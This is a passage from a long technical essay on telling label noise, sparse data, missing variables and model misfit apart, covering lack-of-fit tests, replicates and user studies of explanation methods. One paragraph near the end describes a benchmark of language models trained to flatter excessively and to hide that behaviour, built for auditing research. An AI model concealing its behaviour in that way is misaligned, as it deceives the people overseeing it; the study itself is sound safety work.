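The flexible model worked in region C because it included a wave of exactly the right frequency. A developer who doesn't know the frequency could try several flexible models, see no improvement, and still not know whether the labels are noisy or they haven't found the right model. Methods that estimate aleatoric uncertainty or flag wrong labels are meant to distinguish these cases using the data already collected, but sceptics think that requires an experiment.

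### One reading per input

Suppose a data set has four examples, with labels 0, 1, 0, 1 at x = 1, 2, 3, 4. The function

$$f(x) = \frac{1+\cos(\pi x)}{2}$$

passes through all four points, so the relationship could be complicated and the labels free of noise. The labels could also be four flips of a fair coin, in which case the true mean is ½ everywhere and the noise variance is 0.25.

The wave's perfect fit is no evidence against the coin, because we chose the wave after seeing the labels, and each of the 16 possible sequences has some function that fits it perfectly. This is true even though the labels are certain under the wave and have a probability of only 1/16 under the coin.

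If the wave predicts the next twenty labels correctly, we can practically rule out the coin, which would have about a one in a million chance of matching them all. If the wave gets any wrong, we can rule out that wave, but some other noise-free function fits all 24 labels. A model's error on new examples therefore puts an upper limit on the noise, allowing for chance. But without further assumptions, having only one label per input can never show that there is any noise.

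*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model gives each scan in a large set a 50% probability of needing one. Every scan may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish them. With one label per scan, half the labels are "yes" in both cases.

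Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved a limit on how well any method can estimate the lowest achievable error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier for the recorded features. For any method of estimating it from n examples, and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution of the data for which the method's expected estimation error is at least the nth number for infinitely many n. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, extended this to squared error. The distributions in the proof resemble the example above, with whole numbers as inputs and a label at each one that is either fixed or a coin flip.

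Some methods still converge to the true value for every distribution of this kind, but the speed is not guaranteed. Without further assumptions, a developer cannot know how many examples are enough, and even a billion may be too few.

### Smoothness and a known noise level

One assumption that breaks the tie is smoothness, meaning that the true function cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Devroye and colleagues use it to estimate the noise by pairing each example i with a near neighbour j(i):

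$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_{j(i)} - y_i\big)^2$$

If neighbours have nearly the same true mean, their outputs differ almost entirely because of noise, and half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance.

In region B, comparing adjacent readings correctly estimates the noise at about 1.18. In region C, the result depends on how many of the 100 readings fall within each cycle of the wave. With ten per cycle, the estimate is 0.39, well below the total error of 1.2. With four per cycle, it is 1.2, and region C looks just like region B. So assuming that the function is smooth helps only if it changes little between adjacent examples.

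Those gaps are wide when there are many features. With five or more features, the guaranteed bound on this estimate's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of features. With 30 features, halving that bound takes 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times as much data.

The other assumption is that the noise level is known, for example from an instrument's specifications. The textbook chapter *Testing for Lack of Fit* divides the sum of squared residuals by the known noise variance. If the model is right, the result should be close to the degrees of freedom, which is the number of readings minus the number of fitted parameters. For the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and a constant prediction of ½, the squared residuals add up to 1. If the noise variance is 0.01, the ratio is 100, far above the 5% threshold of 7.8 for three degrees of freedom, so the test rejects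 the constant. If the noise variance is 0.25, the ratio is 4 and the constant is acceptable.

The chapter applies this test to a set of physics measurements whose noise level is known almost exactly, because each one averages many observations. A straight line did poorly on the test, even though it explained 94% of the variance, which most people would call a good fit. The ratio was 22 with eight degrees of freedom, and a correct model would produce a value this high only 0.5% of the time. Adding a squared term reduced the ratio to 3.2 with seven degrees of freedom.

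### Replicates and the lack-of-fit test

A developer who doesn't know the noise level can measure it with replicates, which are several independent readings of the output for the same input. The readings have the same true mean however complicated the relationship is, so any difference between them is noise.

In the X-ray example, a second doctor could label each scan independently. The two doctors will disagree on about half of the scans if the scans are ambiguous, and on none if every scan is clear and the errors come only from the model. Half the fraction of scans they disagree on estimates the noise variance, which is 0.25 in the ambiguous case and zero in the clear one.

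*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) proves a similar result for models that predict a number. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning its predictions are right on average over the inputs it cannot distinguish. Among those inputs, the covariance between the first and second readings equals the variance of the true means, which is the part of the error that a better model could remove. If the developer has only one reading per input and enters it twice, the covariance equals the total variance, and the removable error cannot be separated from the label noise.

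A second reading at every input would easily distinguish regions B and C. The residuals of the two readings around the straight line have a covariance of about zero in region B and 1.0 in region C. Half the average squared gap between the readings, which estimates the noise variance, is 1.18 in region B and 0.2 in region C. The developer would not need to repeat all 100 readings. With ten pairs of readings from a region and normally distributed noise, calling the region noisy if this estimate exceeds 0.45 would be right more than 95% of the time in either region.

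The classical way to use replicates is the lack-of-fit test. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains that the test compares two estimates of the noise, of which only one depends on the model. For n readings at c different inputs and a model with p parameters, the statistic is

$$F = \frac{\sum_i n_i(\bar y_i - \hat y_i)^2/(c-p)}{\sum_i\sum_j (y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2/(n-c)}$$

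where nᵢ is the number of readings at input i, ȳᵢ is their mean and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. The denominator measures how much replicates differ from each other, and the numerator measures how far their means are from the model. If the model is right, F should be close to 1.

Suppose a developer takes two readings at each of three evenly spaced inputs and fits a straight line:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Numerator | Denominator | F |
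|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close readings | 1.0, 1.2 | 3.0, 3.2 | 1.0, 1.2 | 5.33 | 0.02 | 267 |
| Readings 2 apart | 0.1, 2.1 | 2.1, 4.1 | 0.1, 2.1 | 5.33 | 2.00 | 2.7 |

The means are 1.1, 3.1 and 1.1 in both rows, so the best line is flat at about 1.77 and misses the means by the same amounts in each row. The 5% threshold is 10.1. Noise can explain the peak in the middle of the bottom row. In the top row, the readings are too close together for noise to explain the peak, so the developer should reject the line.

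A low F does not prove that the line is right. If the peak in the bottom row were real, the developer would need about seven readings per input to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A model can fail this test while fitting well overall, as with the physics measurements. *Testing for Lack of Fit* describes 13 specimens of a copper-nickel alloy that spent 60 days in sea water. A line relating weight loss to iron content explained 97% of the variance, but F was 9.3, and a value that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The chapter recommends checking that the replicates are genuine before changing the model. Measuring one specimen several times captures measurement error but not the variation between specimens. This makes the denominator of F too small, so a good model can seem to fit badly.

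Replicates are harder to get when there are many features, as Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* points out. But a data set may already contain some. With n examples spread evenly over M possible inputs, about n²/(2M) pairs share the same input. A million examples with 30 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, would include around 470 such pairs.

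This count also helps to explain a result in *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) about confidence intervals for the true mean output that hold for any distribution. Such intervals can shrink towards zero width only if the effective number of different inputs is smaller than n², which is about where repeats become common. With continuous inputs, no two examples match exactly, and the intervals never shrink to zero width however much data the developer collects. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when there are only a few possible inputs and the outputs are bounded, averaging the outputs at each input gives valid intervals that shrink.

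For classifiers, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that the problem is much easier when the true class probabilities are known for each example. With two classes, the lowest achievable error is the smaller of the two probabilities, averaged over all examples. Using four times as many examples typically halves the error in estimating this average. The fraction of annotators who chose each class is a poor substitute for the true probabilities when there are only a few annotators. If the label is a fair coin flip, the smaller fraction averages 0.25 with two annotators, when the correct value is 0.5. With one annotator it is always zero, so every data set seems free of noise.

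### Misfit that looks like noise

In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) wanted a model's misfit to show up as noise. They note that a complicated function can "equally validly" be seen as a simple function with complicated disturbances. For example, x + sin x is a straight line plus a disturbance that depends on x. They therefore expected a network that predicts its own noise variance to predict high variance wherever the network was too small to fit the true function.

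Such a network predicts a mean μ and a variance s for each input, and training minimizes

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s} + \frac{1}{2}\log s$$

For a group of inputs that the network treats alike, the best s is the average squared error, which includes both the noise and the squared bias.

Abbas and colleagues tested this on 5,000 noise-free examples of y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x. A network with three hidden layers fitted the function well, but smaller networks did not, and they predicted high variance where they were wrong. Ensembles and three other measures of epistemic uncertainty did not reliably reflect these errors, because the networks gave the same wrong answers. Jiménez and colleagues later found the same pattern in regularized networks.

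The predicted variance still served its original purpose of helping a learning agent decide when to trust its model of the environment. In a simulated task based loosely on a gymnast swinging on a high bar, an agent that used the predicted variance learned well even with a very small model. An agent that used the disagreement of an ensemble did well at first, but its performance then collapsed. The agent only had to detect that a prediction was unreliable and didn't need to identify the cause. The researchers could identify it because the simulation has no randomness, so they knew the true noise level was zero.

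HeC3 has the same problem, because its residuals contain misfit as well as noise. Let εᵢ be the noise in training label i, and let δᵢ be the gap between the true function and the best linear model at that input. As Nodet and George show, these move an unregularized linear model's prediction away from that of the best linear model by

$$\sum_i a_i(\varepsilon_i + \delta_i)$$

where aᵢ is the weight of label i, so noise and misfit have the same weights.

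### Unmeasured variables

Even a perfect test can call an error noise when a developer could remove it by recording another variable. Devroye and colleagues give an example in which the output is exactly 2X₁ + 2.5X₂ + X₃. The three features are normally distributed with variance 1, and X₂ has a correlation of −0.7 with each of the others. The output has a variance of 0.75. The best possible model has the following error:

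| Features recorded | Lowest achievable squared error |
|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.69 |
| X₂ | 0.59 |
| X₃ | 0.19 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.04 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0.13 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 0.16 |
| All three | 0 |

With X₁ alone, 92% of the variance looks like noise, and no model that uses only X₁ can reduce it. Recording X₂ as well removes almost all of it. In the table, X₁ and X₂ are the worst features on their own but the best pair, so a developer who tested candidate variables one at a time could discard both.

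Replicates can reveal a missing variable if the developer both rereads the same example and compares different examples with the same recorded features. Suppose that, in the version of region B where an unrecorded property accounts for 1.0 of the noise variance of 1.18, the other 0.18 is reading error. Two readings of the same example share the property, so they give a noise variance of 0.18, and the model's remaining error looks like misfit. Two different examples with the same recorded features may differ in the property, so they give 1.18, and the model seems to fit. Both results are correct, and the difference between them points to a missing variable.

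### Errors in the inputs

The recorded inputs can also be wrong, and more data does not cure this. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, studied what happens when every input has random error of the same size. In their example, the output equals the true input z exactly, but the model sees z plus an error with variance 1. One group has a mean z of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The other has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, and is half as large. (The paper's text gives the opposite sizes, but its results fit only these.)

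The variance of z over both groups together is 8/3, so the fitted slope is

$$\frac{8/3}{8/3+1} = \frac{8}{11}$$

instead of 1, even with unlimited data. The flatter line is too low for the group with high values, by 0.55 on average, and too high for the other group, by 0.27. The mean squared errors are 0.90 and 0.64. The smaller group has the larger error, which could easily suggest sparse sampling, although neither group lacks data.

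Reading the outputs again would not help, because they are already exact. Averaging four independent readings of each input would raise the slope to 0.91 and reduce the errors to 0.25 and 0.22. Adding group membership as a feature would stop the model from underestimating one group and overestimating the other. But the model would then give people with the same recorded input different predictions depending on their group.

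Khani and Liang also added errors to the inputs in three real data sets. This widened the gap between groups for students' grades and for crime rates, where the groups had different distributions. The gap did not widen for law students' grades, where the groups were similar.

### Systematic label noise

Systematic errors in the labels are harder to detect because they form a pattern. In the lack-of-fit example, suppose the true relationship is flat at 1.1 and the instrument adds 2.0 to every reading at the middle input. The readings would match the top row of the table, with an F of 267. The developer would conclude that the relationship is complicated and choose a more flexible model, which would learn the instrument's error. If the same instrument produced the test labels, the test error would fall too.

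More readings from this instrument would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. The developer needs a second instrument with a different source of error, or a sample whose true value is known.

### Residuals that recur

Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, propose looking for structured residuals, such as errors that recur in one subgroup or context, and treat them as "signals rather than verdicts". In one of their thought experiments, a classifier is 95% accurate overall but keeps making errors on a small subgroup, even when developers retrain it from different random starting points. This may be because the subgroup has noisier labels or differs from the training data, because a relevant variable is missing, or because the model fails to make distinctions that matter for the subgroup.

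To choose between these explanations, they recommend a test whose result depends on which one is correct. Developers could verify the labels independently, measure the missing context and try a richer model on the same held-out examples. If the errors remain after the first two checks but the richer model removes them, the original model is probably the cause. In a second thought experiment, errors rise after somebody replaces a sensor. Recalibration shows that the new sensor reads too high or too low by a fixed amount, and correcting the readings removes the errors without any change to the model.

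Errors that recur when a developer retrains a model are weak evidence that the model is too simple. If noise puts a test reading in region B 2 above the true line, the reading will still be about 2 above the fitted line after every retraining. Recurrence has to be checked with new readings. The residuals of an old and a new reading at the same input have a correlation of 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, in region C and close to zero in region B. So the proposal is most convincing when it uses replicates, or new examples close enough to serve as replicates.

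Raynal and colleagues have not tested their proposal on data. They suggest a benchmark where the causes of inaccuracy are known, and would consider the method weakened if its tests separated the explanations no better than a general request for more data. They also allow the answer "non-determined" when the data fit several explanations, which is the right answer for the labels 0, 1, 0, 1. Few of the automatic methods can give this answer.

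### Evidence that would decide a real case

Each kind of explanation can support a limited claim, but not a full diagnosis. Feature descriptions can suggest which variable or instrument to check. Similar examples with different outputs are evidence of noise to the extent that the relationship is smooth and no variable is missing. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from one reading per input is meaningful only if the model can fit the true relationship. Training histories can help find isolated wrong labels, but not errors shared across examples.

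Sceptics are right that changing the data or the model gives stronger evidence than explanations do, but if a more flexible model doesn't improve accuracy, that proves little.

| Source of the error | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Random label noise | Independent readings of the same example differ about as much as the model's errors |
| Complicated relationship | Readings agree, and a more flexible model with the same features predicts new examples better |
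| Unmeasured variable | Readings of the same example agree, but examples with the same recorded features have different outputs |
| Errors in the inputs | Repeated measurements of the inputs differ, and averaging them reduces the error |
| Systematic mislabelling | A second instrument or annotator gives consistently different readings |

A developer could take twenty old farmhouses from the weak region and look up each price in a second source, such as the tax records, that was not copied from the first. If the two prices often differ by as much as the model's errors, the developer should correct the labels. If they agree, the developer could measure the floor areas again and compare farmhouses whose recorded features are nearly identical. Large price differences between them would suggest a missing variable, such as condition or land. If their prices are similar and the model still predicts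 them badly, a more flexible model is worth trying.

Some outputs can be observed only once for a given input. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen only once per patient, and regard this limit as part of the problem rather than a fault of their method. A developer can instead compare very similar patients, but has to assume that the risk changes smoothly between them and that no important variable is missing.

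## Do explanations lead people to the right cause?

When nobody can repeat a measurement, a developer has to judge the cause from the existing data and the model. Supporters of explanations expect people to identify the true fault more often with an explanation than from the predictions and the error score alone, but sceptics doubt this. Testing it requires models whose faults are already known, so researchers usually plant the faults themselves.

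### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four faults in image classifiers and checked whether feature attributions revealed them. An image's attribution is a map highlighting the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. They tested fifteen methods of computing these maps, including LIME and an approximation of Shapley values.

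The first fault was a misleading background. Every bird in the training set appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds well enough to tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. The maps revealed this, as their similarity to the maps for the background alone was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. A stricter comparison, against a mask that gave all the weight to the background, produced values between 0.44 and 0.70 for thirteen methods but below 0.08 for the other two.

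For the second fault, the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared two maps of the same image, one from a model trained on its correct label and one from a model trained on the wrong label. The maps' similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could not reliably identify a mislabelled image from its map. This may be partly because many maps show where the evidence is but not which label it supports. In a model with two classes, the probability of "bird" is one minus the probability of "dog", so a map of absolute gradients is the same for both classes.

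The third fault was a software error that reset some of the model's parameters to random values. Several methods produced almost the same map as before after the upper layers were reset. The fourth was an input unlike the training data, such as a picture of a shoe given to a model trained on handwritten digits. The maps often looked normal. With the simplest gradient method, maps from the wrong model and the right one had a similarity of 0.70, although their pixel rankings had a correlation of only about 0.001.

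Flipped labels are label noise, and unfamiliar inputs are an extreme case of sparse sampling. The background fault is also partly due to sparse sampling, because the training set contained no birds in bamboo forests. None of the four faults arose because a relationship was too complicated for the model.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for the model trained on wrong labels. But the testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. Most noticed that the map for the model that relied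 on backgrounds highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended that model.

Every tester saw a map, so the study cannot show how much the maps helped. The researchers also warn that testers may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are familiar. A tester who cannot recognise a wrong answer might pay more attention to the map.

### Replications and a reply

A larger study added the missing comparison group. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some saw only predictions, and the others also saw an attribution map, a ranking of concepts by importance, or the most influential training examples. The researchers told half of the groups which misleading signals a model might rely on. The table gives the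 median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept ranking | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept ranking clearly rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, maps and concept rankings lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. This is some evidence that they made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 does not show that people identified a fault. The maps also raised false alarms, because they tended to highlight a hospital tag in an image even when the model did not rely on it.

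Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 models that relied on a planted artefact, such as a small square in the corner of each image, and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time from attribution maps and 89% from influential examples, compared with 50% for guessing. When the artefact was random noise across the whole image, the figures were 72% and 80%.

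This shows that the explanations contain the information, but the classifier had learned from labelled explanations of 70 models with the same artefact. A developer usually has only one model and does not know what to look for.

The study closest to a diagnosis of label noise is *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023). They trained one model to detect buses and trains, and another on data where the images labelled as buses and trains showed cars, vans and trucks. People with machine learning experience then predicted which model would be right about a given image. Without explanations, their predictions were correct 67.8% of the time. With one kind of attribution map, they were correct 80.0% of the time if they saw the maps only while learning about the models, and 48.9% if they also saw them during the test. Neither difference was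 statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The participants also described the models in their own words. Of those without explanations, 16.7% mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 12.5% of those with real attribution maps and 41.7% of those with artificial maps designed to reveal the answer. These percentages are consistent with 1 of 6, 3 of 24 and 5 of 12 people. So there is little sign that real maps helped people notice the mislabelling, and the benefit of the artificial maps could be due to chance.

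In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change the model's answer. If the model had found no bus or train in an image, blurring never made it find one. Of the people without explanations, 83.3% noticed this, compared with 12.5% of those shown real maps. If these percentages represent five of six people and three of 24, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The maps probably drew people's attention to details and away from this simple pattern.

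Explanations help more when people only have to spot errors. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports an experiment in which a new way of choosing similar examples helped non-experts judge whether predictions were right. In the RETRO-VIZ study, analysts read plots of neighbouring examples as intended. Neither study shows that people could name the cause of the errors.

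### Hypotheses about error slices

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether people's conclusions about error slices were true. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and grouped its errors with two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot. They also made comparison groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, 20 images at a time, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on.

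The researchers then found new photographs that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses:

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the description (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
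| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino clearly did better than random errors, while the difference for PlaneSpot could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that an explanation helps people find a weak region. But more than a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino were wrong, and a developer who acted on a wrong one would collect data or relabel images for a group that has no special problem.

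People could not use how well the images fitted together to tell which of their hypotheses were wrong. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. This can happen because the methods favour images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a detector misses 30% of giraffes everywhere, including 30 of the 100 that stand among trees. A slice made up mostly of those 30 photographs seems to show that trees cause the misses, although the detector is just as likely to miss giraffes elsewhere.

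Three people described each slice. All three agreed on only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three disagreed on 30%. The task was also easier than a diagnosis, since participants had to say where the model did badly but not why. In a later study, *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared two slice discovery tools and all preferred the new one, but the study did not measure whether their conclusions were correct.

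Influential training examples also leave room for disagreement about the cause. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) lists ideas from a survey about a model's errors. Some answers attributed the errors to mislabelled training data and others to a misleading correlation. The suggested repairs ranged from removing noisy examples to collecting new ones.

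### Language models as diagnosticians

If people struggle to interpret the evidence, a language model might interpret it for them. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) tested this on 260 simulated incidents in which the readings from a tank or heated vessel differed from what was expected. The process might have changed, the instrument might be faulty, or something might have corrupted the value on its way to the operator. The first is a real change and the other two are errors in the recorded values, so the task resembles choosing between a complicated relationship and label noise.

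A set of fixed statistical tests, the detectors, named the right cause in 90.0% of incidents. Four language models received the detectors' evidence without their verdict. The evidence included, for example, how far a level had moved compared with its normal noise. The best model was right in 59.2% of incidents:

| | Process change (60) | Instrument fault (100) | Data corruption (100) | All incidents |
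|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 54 | 80 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 54 | 60 | 20 | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 38 | 87 | 29 | 59.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1 | 63 | 57 | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 55 | 61 | 20 | 52.3% |

With only the raw readings, the models identified the right cause in 5% to 41% of incidents. Two of them attributed almost every incident to the instrument, so they identified at least 98 of the 100 instrument faults but no other cause.

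The models could not correct the detectors either. The best model correctly diagnosed 9 of the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, but misdiagnosed 89 of the 234 that the detectors got right. When Klymenko instead gave the models the detectors' diagnosis and asked them to explain it, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed automatic checks of their form, numbers and stated cause. The rules required the models to accept the diagnosis, so all the explanations that passed for the 26 wrong diagnoses gave the wrong cause. A clear explanation is therefore no evidence that the diagnosis is right.

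Klymenko tested only four small language models, all of which run on a single graphics card, so these results do not show what the best language models can do. The detectors also had an advantage because the same person built them and the benchmark, and because the written evidence left out some of the information they use, such as how they weigh their tests.

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tested seven proprietary models on a harder task, searching a data system for the source of a planted fault. In one case, a dashboard showed daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table was supplying the previous day's exchange rates. On average, the models named the right source 48% of the time. In 18% of those correct answers, the model had inspected less than half of the evidence linking the fault to the symptom. The models therefore named the right source after inspecting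 at least half of that evidence in roughly 39% of all cases. The 48% success rate is not comparable with the rate in Klymenko's study, because a data system has many more possible sources of error than the three causes in that study.

This suggests that automated diagnosis should use a test with a known error rate, such as comparing repeated readings, to identify the cause whenever such a test exists. A language model can plan the tests and explain their results. If the model has to identify the cause itself, its developers should score it on planted faults and check what evidence it looked at.

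### When equally accurate models give different explanations

Even someone who reads an explanation correctly can be misled, because another model with the same accuracy might have had a different explanation. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions, one for each combination of 100 regularization strengths and 100 splits of the data, to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Strongly and weakly regularized models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but relied on different genes. HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes for strongly regularized models in 73 of the 100 splits, and for weakly regularized models in none. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

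A small linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose two standardized features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the output. With very strong regularization, their weights are in proportion to 0.6 and 0.5, so they look about equally important. Without regularization, the weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{0.6-0.8\times 0.5}{1-0.8^2} = 0.56, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.5-0.8\times 0.6}{1-0.8^2} = 0.06$$

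and the second feature seems almost irrelevant. Yet the two sets of weights explain 34% and 36% of the variance, once we rescale the predictions to fit the output. If the second feature contained recording errors, a developer would be much less likely to check it after looking at the unregularized model.

Averaging the explanations of many models does not necessarily help. Bensmail simulated researchers who try a range of regularization strengths and report the 50 genes with the highest average importance. On average, 41 of those genes matched a single fitted model, and the chosen range mainly determined which model that was. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 such reports. When Bensmail reconstructed a published study and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients, the closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 reported genes, and no gene appeared in all 20. A developer should therefore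 repeat an explanation with other reasonable settings and samples before acting on it, although even an explanation that stays the same may not identify the cause.

### Attributions for complex models

Attributions for single predictions are also harder to trust when the model is complex. They can be unstable where data are sparse, and they can mislead even where data are plentiful. Suppose a flexible model has learned the wave in region C perfectly. LIME's straight-line approximation is flat at a crest, which suggests that the feature has no effect, but steep a quarter of a cycle later. If LIME's neighbourhood spans many cycles, the line is nearly flat everywhere. A developer could not tell from any of these lines that the relationship is a wave.

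In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three explanation methods on 32 data sets and three types of model: LIME, an approximation of Shapley values, and a method that replaces one feature at a time. They measured whether the attributions matched the model's behaviour and stayed stable under small changes to the input. More accurate models did not reliably have better attributions. Pereira and colleagues conclude that attribution quality depends more on the complexity of the model's decision boundaries, which depends on the complexity of the data.

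This is an inference, because they did not measure the boundaries directly, but they found a weak to moderate correlation between the number of features and the measures of quality. The strongest correlation, 0.71, was for how widely an attribution spreads over the features. That measure can range from 0 to the logarithm of the number of features, so some of the correlation comes from how the measure is defined.

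They also compared inputs that all three models got right with inputs that all three got wrong, in ten bands of model performance. In eight of the ten, LIME's attributions matched the model's behaviour less well for the wrong predictions. This result matters more for diagnosis because the wrong predictions are the ones a developer wants to explain.

### Narrowing the search

Defenders of explanations can accept most of this and still argue that an explanation is useful if it tells a developer where to look first. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports such a case in models that predict whether students will answer a question correctly. Duplicated rows in the data had leaked the answer into a feature that measures recent success. The researchers found the leak by removing features and checking the effect on the model, and they note that overall accuracy would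 not reliably have revealed it. The feature ranked first of thirteen in importance before they rebuilt the data and fifth afterward.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, narrow the search further by linking an error to specific regions of specific training images. They found harmful training examples and misleading patches that ordinary attributions had missed.

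This helps more when there are more possibilities. A developer who checks thirteen features in random order needs seven checks on average to find a single faulty one, so a ranking that puts it first saves six. With three equally likely causes, random order takes two checks on average. If an explanation suggests the right cause 60% of the time, and the other two are equally likely when it is wrong, the average falls only to 1.6. The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for finding the faulty feature, slice or batch of labels, but much less convincing for choosing between sparse sampling, label noise and a complicated relationship.

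The saving also depends on the developer making the check, because someone who goes straight from the explanation to a repair would choose the wrong repair 40% of the time. The type of explanation may also matter. *EXMOS* (2024), a study of healthcare experts who tried to improve a model's training data, found that explanations of the model's overall behaviour were of limited use in guiding their changes.

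### A trial with known causes

None of these studies has measured how often people choose correctly between the three causes with and without an explanation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a good design for such a trial, although it studies hidden behaviour in language models. The researchers trained 56 models to have a behaviour such as excessive flattery and not to admit it. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour, using chat alone or chat plus one tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool, and 22.3% with a tool meant to make the model more honest. Some tools produced informative output but did not help, because the investigator rarely used them, could not separate the useful output from noise, or did not turn it into a hypothesis.

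For weak regions, researchers could start with a sound data set and model, choose a region, and introduce one cause of error at a time. They could delete most of the training examples there, corrupt the labels, or use a model too simple for the relationship. They would adjust each fault to give the region the same error, as in regions A, B and C, so that nobody could guess the cause from the error alone. Some cases should have a missing variable or no fault, and others should be impossible to diagnose from the data provided, so that "cannot tell" is the right answer.

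Every participant in the study should know where the weak region is and have access to the predictions and training data. Otherwise, an explanation could seem to reveal the cause when it only helped people find the region. Each participant would then be randomly assigned to receive nothing more, one type of explanation, or an explanation from an unrelated model. The last group would show whether people do better merely because they have something extra to study.

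Participants would name a cause and choose a repair, and the researchers would make the repair and measure the error again. The researchers need to check both the diagnosis and the repair, because a repair can reduce the error even when the diagnosis is wrong, as averaging does in region A. They should also report results separately for each cause, so that a participant who always blames the labels does not seem skilled at finding label noise.

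The trial would have to be much larger than most studies so far. It would need about 133 independent diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from one correct diagnosis in three to one in two. Im and colleagues seem to have had six people per group. Language models could work through the same cases cheaply, but their results would not show whether the explanations help people.
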